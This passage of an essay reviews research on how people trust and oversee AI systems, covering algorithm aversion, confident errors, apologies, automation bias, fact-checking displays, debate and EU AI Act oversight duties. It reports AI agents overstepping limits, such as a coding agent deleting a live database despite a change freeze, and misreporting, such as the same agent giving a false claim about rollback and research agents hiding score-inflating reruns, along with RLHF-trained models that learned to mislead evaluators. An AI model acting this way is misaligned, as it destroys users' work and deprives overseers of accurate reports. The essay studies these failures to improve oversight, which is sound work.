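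Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the stranger mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

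Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the parents had seen only its failures. A system that confuses car seats with baby food might also misread other questions. The experiment did not test whether strange mistakes predict more failures than ordinary ones do.

The cause of a false denial determines what the denial reveals about the model. When Gemini 3 Pro insisted that it was not 2025, the error was good evidence that it would mishandle other recent events without a search tool, but weak evidence about its knowledge of chemistry. The error also showed that the model could sound certain when it was wrong, which is a reason for caution on any subject.

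People often generalize more broadly than this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalize from a model's right and wrong answers. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people misjudge where those models are reliable.

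Errors on easy tasks don't always reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

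Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, so participants knew what to expect from the tool either way. The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25, so the tool's value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by six. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well.

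### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors. In five studies, 2,367 participants forecast how well business students had performed or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could also use a statistical model's forecasts. Before choosing which forecasts would determine their bonus, some saw the model's past results, some saw the results of human forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither.

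In every study, human forecasts had more error than the model's, by 15 to 29% for the students and 90 to 97% for the airline rankings. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four, this was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human forecasts.

Confidence dropped partly because people had expected too much of the model. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was still far too many. They were right to think less of the model, but to choose well they also had to compare it with the alternative, which was worse.

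Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in the human forecasts, so these results don't show that people generally avoid algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes mixed evidence, in which people resist algorithms in matters of taste, such as recommending books and jokes, and after seeing one err. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

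Forecasting errors also differ from false denials. Nobody can predict every student's career, so even a good model will sometimes be wrong. Denying what a clear photograph shows is much harder to excuse because the system already has the photograph, so it may be reasonable to lose confidence in that system's reading of photographs.

### Confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track how trust changes after confident mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers had invented the questions' premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result.

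The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and more confident when it was right. But one group saw five wrong answers in a row, on questions 11 to 15, each with 70 to 100% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw no such answers. They also judged the AI correctly only 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the other group. Right answers with misleadingly low confidence reduced trust less.

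Another experiment varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no clear effect. People who saw five bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, while people who saw none bet 6.6 and then 6.8. Over the same period, the judgments of people who saw five improved from 86% correct to 90%, close to the other group's 92%. They had largely relearned when to believe the AI, but they still bet less. In the life-support simulation, Reichenbach and colleagues likewise found that the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did.

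The loss of trust also spread from one subject to the other. When the AI gave confidently wrong answers only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, more than half as much. Some caution about the other subject was reasonable, since the same system produced the confidence figures for both.

### Apologies, corrections and insistence

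When users challenged Grok about the photograph from Gaza, it first defended its sources and only later acknowledged the error. Research on robots suggests that this is a poor way to keep trust. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accept fault can restore more trust than denials of responsibility, which in some conditions are worse than no response. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as errors accumulate, and a robot that fails again after making a promise loses more trust than one that fails again after a simpler response.

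A chatbot may also keep more trust if it corrects itself before anyone else does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three reduced belief in it about equally. But people who got the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after Dr. Kerry.

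Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody rated Drew before the error and no group used a version that made no error. It shows that Drew was rated more credible when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it. Drew also raised the error unprompted. A chatbot that admits an error only after a user shows it a calendar has shown less ability to find its own mistakes.

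People can also regain trust in an AI that has not become more reliable. Grok repeated its error the day after acknowledging it, so a user who had regained trust in it would have been misled again. Sen and Lee cite research in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, but trust rose above its original level when people were shown that the system had improved.

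Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies in scripted conversations. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they favored an empathic apology after gender-biased career advice and had no clear preference after an invented citation. The study did not measure whether they trusted the chatbot afterward.

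The same study included a chatbot that insisted on its mistake whatever the user said, but only as an attention check. The researchers presumably expected any attentive person to reject it. There is little direct evidence on how such insistence affects trust, although users of Bing and Gemini experienced it.

### Errors that no single case reveals

People can also fail to lose trust when they should. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

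The labels were meaningless, because both kinds of patient responded the same way. The drug worked in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, and did nothing in the second, with 118. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
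|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

A person can catch a false denial by looking at the piece of evidence it contradicts. Physicians couldn't find the error in these labels by looking at a single patient, because a "highly sensitive" patient might stay ill and a "less sensitive" one might recover even if the labels were accurate. They had to track recovery rates for treated and untreated patients of both kinds.

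The physicians' choices also made the evidence misleading. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in that group would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. Anyone who simply counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. The average physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug.

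With so few patients, chance would often produce a gap of 10 points or more between the two groups' recovery rates, even among treated patients, so a physician who trusted the AI could reasonably still suspect a modest difference. But chance can't explain the high ratings for a drug that did nothing. In both experiments, the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have based their ratings on that figure without comparing it with recovery in untreated patients.

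The experiments don't show that the physicians deferred because the label came from an AI. No group received the same label from a person, and Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. The physicians also weren't told how well the system had been tested, and they didn't have the usual medical histories.

Still, the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after treating all the patients. Most had apparently not noticed anything wrong, so they had no reason to trust it less. A software agent that occasionally reports a failed test as passed could also keep its user's trust if the user doesn't notice.

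### Confidence in oneself

Whether people follow an AI depends on how much they trust it compared with themselves, and either kind of trust can change without the other. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing a model's errors lowered participants' confidence in the model but did not significantly change their confidence in their own forecasts. When the standard for earning a bonus was easier, participants' confidence in their own forecasts rose from 2.67 to 3.20 on a five-point scale, their confidence in the model barely changed, and they bet on the model less often.

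How researchers ask about self-confidence can also affect the answer. Participants who saw their own errors did not report significantly less confidence in their forecasts. But when asked how often they would come within five percentiles of a student's true result, they said 27% of the time, while people who had seen no results said 37%.

The betting game measured a mixture of both kinds of trust. Participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet may have meant they doubted their own ability to tell when it was right.

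Some evidence suggests that contradiction lowers people's confidence in their own judgment or memory. People who kept their diagnosis after an AI voice recommended a different one became slightly less confident in their own. A researcher's false denials weakened people's belief in their memories of simple actions. Misleading summaries and chatbots also lowered confidence in accurate memories, at least immediately afterward.

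None of these experiments measured whether people trusted their eyesight or memory less in general, or how they felt after catching an AI in a false denial. Someone who checks a calendar and finds that the AI was wrong might become more confident, because they were right even though the AI sounded certain. If they have only a memory, they can't confirm it this way and may keep doubting it, even while trusting the AI less.

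### Too much trust and too little

Both kinds of mistake did measurable harm in these experiments. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the average physician treated about ten fewer "less sensitive" patients than "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so believing the label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

Rejecting good advice can cost people money. In the first forecasting study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. In the betting game, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers later earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents for those who had seen none, although the AI had returned to its usual accuracy.

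People can avoid both harms if they learn which tasks an AI does well. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55% of participants settled on this division, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

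In that experiment, giving the AI every problem would have meant 12 fewer correct answers per 100 easy problems. Rejecting it completely because of its mistakes on easy problems would have meant 43 fewer per 100 hard ones.

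## People who check AI work

An overseer, such as an engineer who reviews an agent's code or an editor who checks an AI's summary, usually reads the AI's own account of its work before seeing the log, code or source behind it. The overseer may miss a false statement in that account by never opening the record, even if it is easy to open, or by opening it and overlooking the contradiction.

### Reports that did not match the record

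In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and called it "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. He later recovered the data himself.

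Evidence against the agent's statement was easy to find. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback also reverses database changes, and faults Lemkin for not reading it. This fits the definition of weak automation bias. But Lemkin had some excuse. The agent had just confessed to a serious mistake, which may have made its next statement more believable, and a rollback discards all later work, which was a reason not to try one. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent and found it was wrong.

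Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts. As The Stack points out, he didn't publish the whole exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent checked for a backup before it answered. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the agent also faked data.

Research agents provide a better documented case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded gains from outside the task.

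Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

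Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so these were misleading omissions rather than false denials. An omission can be harder to catch, because no sentence in the write-up contradicts the log. The overseer has to know that the number of training runs matters and look for it, much as the students in the flight simulator had to watch their gauges for events the aid never announced.

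Other agents have had similar problems. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents. Both tests used open-ended research tasks that agents mostly failed, so neither gives an error rate for everyday reports.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has violated instructions or taken a shortcut. This could reveal information that a model would otherwise leave out, but the overseer still needs some way to check the confession, since it is also a statement by the AI.

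### Evaluators under time pressure

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this process could teach the model to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

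In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They scored the answers with reward models based on human judgments. They had too few human judgments to do the same for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how their evaluators checked code.

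The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run them. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
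|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more persuasive. When defending wrong answers, the trained question-answering models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

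Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score how good an argument sounded.

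Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, using a newer model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They conclude that the flaws produced the original result. But when they put the flaws back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the model was still not exploiting the reward. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. A model can also become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, but Chandna and colleagues did not run the new test with human evaluators needed to detect this.

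The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* says such flaws probably don't explain most of the effect. This version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to read it.

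The dispute over how often ordinary training produces misleading models doesn't change what the evaluators did. Even before the RLHF training, they accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong answers, although they earned more for correct judgments and had the evidence in front of them. Lack of time was probably a large part of the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, and most people can read only about a fifth of that in three minutes.

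If the critics are right, Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering models to argue about passages that the models had mostly not seen, and evaluators who had the whole passage often believed the models. That would also make the experiment more like a false denial than the researchers intended.

The same incentive may operate outside the laboratory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way. Checking takes a lot of work, and people who rate answers for training usually skip it.

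### Showing two possible answers

An AI could help overseers by indicating when it is unsure and showing them the alternatives. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online, using questions that covered science, fact-checking, long documents and deception. Earlier rater experiments at Google DeepMind had found that the form of the help matters.

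On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model was right 37.7% of the time. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

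The gains were small when counted in questions. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions and wrong on 76. People answered about eight more questions correctly where the model was right and about four more where it was wrong. They used the model's correct answers, but there is little sign that the help made them better at catching its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. The averages don't fully support that description, since people did slightly better with the model's wrong answers than they had alone. Some difference between the two gains is also unavoidable, because a pair of answers that includes the right one is more useful than a pair that may not. A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that the difference could be due to chance.

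The researchers' other observations are better evidence of over-reliance. On tedious questions, some people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking the text. They also tended to settle on the first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct.

The participants weren't experts, and an experienced engineer reading a familiar kind of log might do much better. But even with experts, the design would be limited, because Xu and colleagues offered help only where the model was uncertain, and a false denial usually comes from a model that expresses no uncertainty.

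Researchers tried to combine human and AI answers on 952 questions. The model alone was right on 68.9% of them, and people were right on another 8.9% that the model got wrong. Someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored 77.8%. The best rule based on the confidence of the model and the people scored 69.3%, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On questions about deception, the model's confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

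One set of those questions was about sabotage by AI agents, so answering them was similar to an overseer's job. The human participants' majority answer was right on 42.2% of these questions, and the model's was right on 57.8%. But people tended to notice signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model tended to notice sabotage hidden in routine operations.

Xu and colleagues also had the model break questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with long documents but not at all with deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who works from an AI-written checklist could miss suspicious behavior in the same way, even if they read everything correctly.

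### Opening the log and noticing the error

To catch a false statement by checking an agent's log, an overseer has to open the log and then notice the contradiction. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, and 40 of them contain a false statement that the log contradicts. The overseer opens the logs for 30% of the reports, chosen at random, and notices half of the contradictions in those logs. On average, the overseer opens the logs for 12 of the 40 false reports and catches six.

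| Logs opened | Contradictions noticed in opened logs | False statements caught | False statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 6 | 34 |
| 60% | 50% | 12 | 28 |
| 30% | 90% | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| 60% | 90% | 21.6 | 18.4 |

An overseer who opens twice as many logs catches six more false statements, and one who notices more of the contradictions catches 4.8 more. Doing both catches 15.6 more, which is greater than the sum of the separate gains because the overseer also notices more of the contradictions in the extra logs. Each improvement has a limited effect without the other. An overseer who opened every log but noticed only half of the contradictions would still miss 20 false statements, and one who noticed every contradiction but opened only 30% of the logs would miss 28.

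The 30% figure is arbitrary, but noticing half of the contradictions is realistic for difficult material. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 47.9% of the programming model's wrong answers after the model was trained. A single line reading "3 tests failed" should be much easier to catch, unless the overseer is tired or looks at the line without noticing the failure.

The two rates can also affect each other. If an overseer opens twice as many logs in the same working day but reads each one less carefully, the share of contradictions they notice might fall from 50% to 25%, and they would still catch six false statements. Requiring staff to open every log would not increase the number caught if the share noticed fell to 15%.

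Choosing which logs to open can help an overseer catch more false statements without adding work. If the riskiest 30% of reports contained 60% of the false statements, opening those logs would catch 12 instead of six. But if false reports sounded so convincing that the overseer checked only 15% of them, the overseer would catch only three. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence would be a poor basis for choosing, so an overseer might do better to choose by the harm an error would cause or by the kinds of task the agent has failed at before.

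Overseers who miss contradictions can also underestimate how often the agent is wrong. In the original example, the overseer finds six false statements in 300 logs and could conclude that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate is 4%. They may then trust it more and open fewer logs. An overseer who noticed 90% of the contradictions would estimate 3.6%.

### The legal duty of oversight

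Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

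As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the systems listed in the act's Annex III. These systems cover eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The remaining high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the human oversight obligations for the Annex III systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

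Ordinary software development is not on the Annex III list, so even after those dates Article 14 would usually not protect an engineer who checks a coding agent's reports or a user in Lemkin's position.

Awareness of bias has helped little in experiments, which is one argument against relying on awareness. Many of the students in the simulators followed wrong advice despite warnings and instructions to check. Someone who looks at a contradiction without noticing it has nothing to act on, even if they know about bias in general.

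A duty to be aware may also put the blame on the wrong party. If a company gives one person 1,000 reports and time to open 300 logs, that person will miss at least 28 of the 40 false statements on average, however alert they are. After an accident, the company could cite the training it gave and blame the overseer who approved the report.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that awareness is only one item on its list. Most of the article concerns the design of the system, and Article 26 makes the employer responsible for training and support, which arguably includes allowing time for checking. Some preparation also works. Training about specific kinds of error helped students in the flight simulator reject wrong directives, and seeing the aid fail once helped those running the life-support system. Employers could provide both kinds of preparation. The law covers uses as different as exam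 grading and border control, so it can hardly prescribe one procedure for every use.

The law does require more than awareness, as the reply says. But the successful flight training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce, which most closely match the omissions in the Epoch write-ups. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. It comes closest to requiring an actual check in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

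Employers could measure an overseer's catch rate by planting known errors among real reports. Forty planted errors could be enough to distinguish an overseer who rarely catches errors from one who catches about half. An overseer who catches 15% would usually find between two and ten of them, while one who catches 54%, as in the last row of the table, would usually find between 15 and 28.

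## Designs that show evidence instead of verdicts

How many errors an overseer catches also depends on what the AI shows them. If the AI quotes the test log instead of reporting only "no tests failed", the overseer can read the evidence rather than just accept or reject a conclusion. Experiments with fact-checkers suggest that showing evidence is often safer, although it doesn't help everyone.

### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

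*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which people judged whether single sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Participants could search the web, and the researchers scored their judgments against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

The researchers also trained an AI model to do the job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied useful quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

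But on the 280 sentences for which the model's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed accepting the model's high-confidence verdicts and leaving the other sentences to people. They then tested whether the model could still help people judge those other sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were.

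They divided a new round of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the model's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the word-for-word quotations the model had selected from web pages. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning (with the quotations behind it), its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. Every display included a warning that the information might be misleading.

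The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues don't state the 45% figure, but it follows from the other numbers they report.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

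The quotations helped people when the model's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance: people became more accurate when the model was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. When people saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict, the drop in their accuracy when the model was wrong was not statistically significant.

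The quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall, but this result is less certain than the evidence of over-reliance. With nine displays to compare, chance alone would produce at least one difference this strong about one time in five. The group that saw only quotations was also not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts.

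Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Rewards seemed to work better in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, but participants also received immediate feedback.

Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in how they measured over-reliance. They sorted the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, but did not check whether everything else on the screen was right. A model that reached the wrong verdict may still have found accurate and useful quotations. The 64.0% figure therefore shows that people could safely use evidence gathered by a mistaken model, but not that they could resist misleading evidence.

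### Practised raters

The researchers later repeated the test with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unaided raters judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, slightly better than the earlier group had done with quotations. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

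Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotations gave them little new information. The verdicts were wrong for about two in five of these sentences and could still mislead the raters. People could take part in more than one of the later experiments, so what they learned from one display may have affected how they worked with another.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people's skills change. An employer who tests a display on new staff can't assume it will still help them a year later. Quotations seem the safer default because they stopped helping but did not become harmful.

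### Status and command displays

Aviation researchers found a similar pattern with much simpler aids. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. A status display told some pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail. A command display gave others the same information and told them what to do about it. Both displays improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but wrong information did more harm when it came with a command.

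In a 2007 study using a command-and-control task, Rovira and colleagues compared an aid that organized information with three that supported the decision itself. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one best choice.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people spent more time checking an aid's diagnoses when the aid would also carry out repairs unless they vetoed them. But time pressure differed between the groups. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an aid that gave only a diagnosis misled about as many students as aids that also recommended or carried out the repair.

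These experiments compared conclusions about what was happening with instructions about what to do. But a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a message that the ice is on the tail, is already a verdict. An agent's report that all tests passed contains no instruction, but it can mislead an overseer as easily as a wrong diagnosis. Jain and colleagues removed the conclusion as well as the instruction.

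### Two AIs that disagree

People could also hear from a second AI that argues the opposite case, then decide which AI is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each AI is meant to have an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Each person recorded an answer, then spent three rounds questioning either two opposing AIs or a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

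The single adviser came close to issuing a false denial when it argued against an answer that the person had got right. This happened in 140 sessions, and people kept the right answer in only 49.3% of them. Many may have been guessing at first, since they got only about 62% of the true-or-false claims right before hearing from the AI. But even when people had the right answer and were at least 70% confident in it, they ended up wrong 26.7% of the time after hearing a single adviser, including sessions in which it agreed with them. After a debate, they ended up wrong 13.1% of the time.

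A debate always includes an AI that defends the right answer, and this helped people with mainstream views on COVID-19. They gave up a right answer in about 13% of debates, compared with 60.5% of sessions in which a single adviser argued against it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting figure. Even after the debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

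Debate did not help the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. Raters who saw two opposing outputs were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters who saw the debate seem to have ignored it, since it did not significantly affect their accuracy whether the model's verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues note that the model was not trained to argue both sides and that the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display.

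The baseline was also stronger, because the unaided fact-checkers could search the web. The other two experiments compared people's answers after a debate with their first impressions. A debate may therefore improve on a first impression without improving on a proper check. Two AIs arguing over whether a log contains the line "3 tests failed" would waste time, since anyone can read the log. A debate could be more useful for interpreting a shadow on a scan, provided both AIs had received the scan.

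### Deciding before the AI answers

Another proposed remedy is to require people to make a decision before they get the AI's answer, as Rahman and colleagues' participants had to do. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that this requirement can reduce over-reliance. It makes people think about the evidence before they have an AI answer to copy.

However, recording an answer first gives people limited protection once the AI disagrees. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half of participants gave up a right answer when a single adviser opposed it. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, participants gave up their recorded answers nearly as often. Neither experiment included people who skipped the first answer, so people might have deferred even more without that step.

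An overseer might have to open the log and mark the run as passed or failed before the agent's report appears. This would prevent the simplest form of weak automation bias, but it would take time on every run. The recorded judgment is useful even if the overseer later changes their mind, because software can flag its disagreement with the report for another check.

### Stating how confident the AI is

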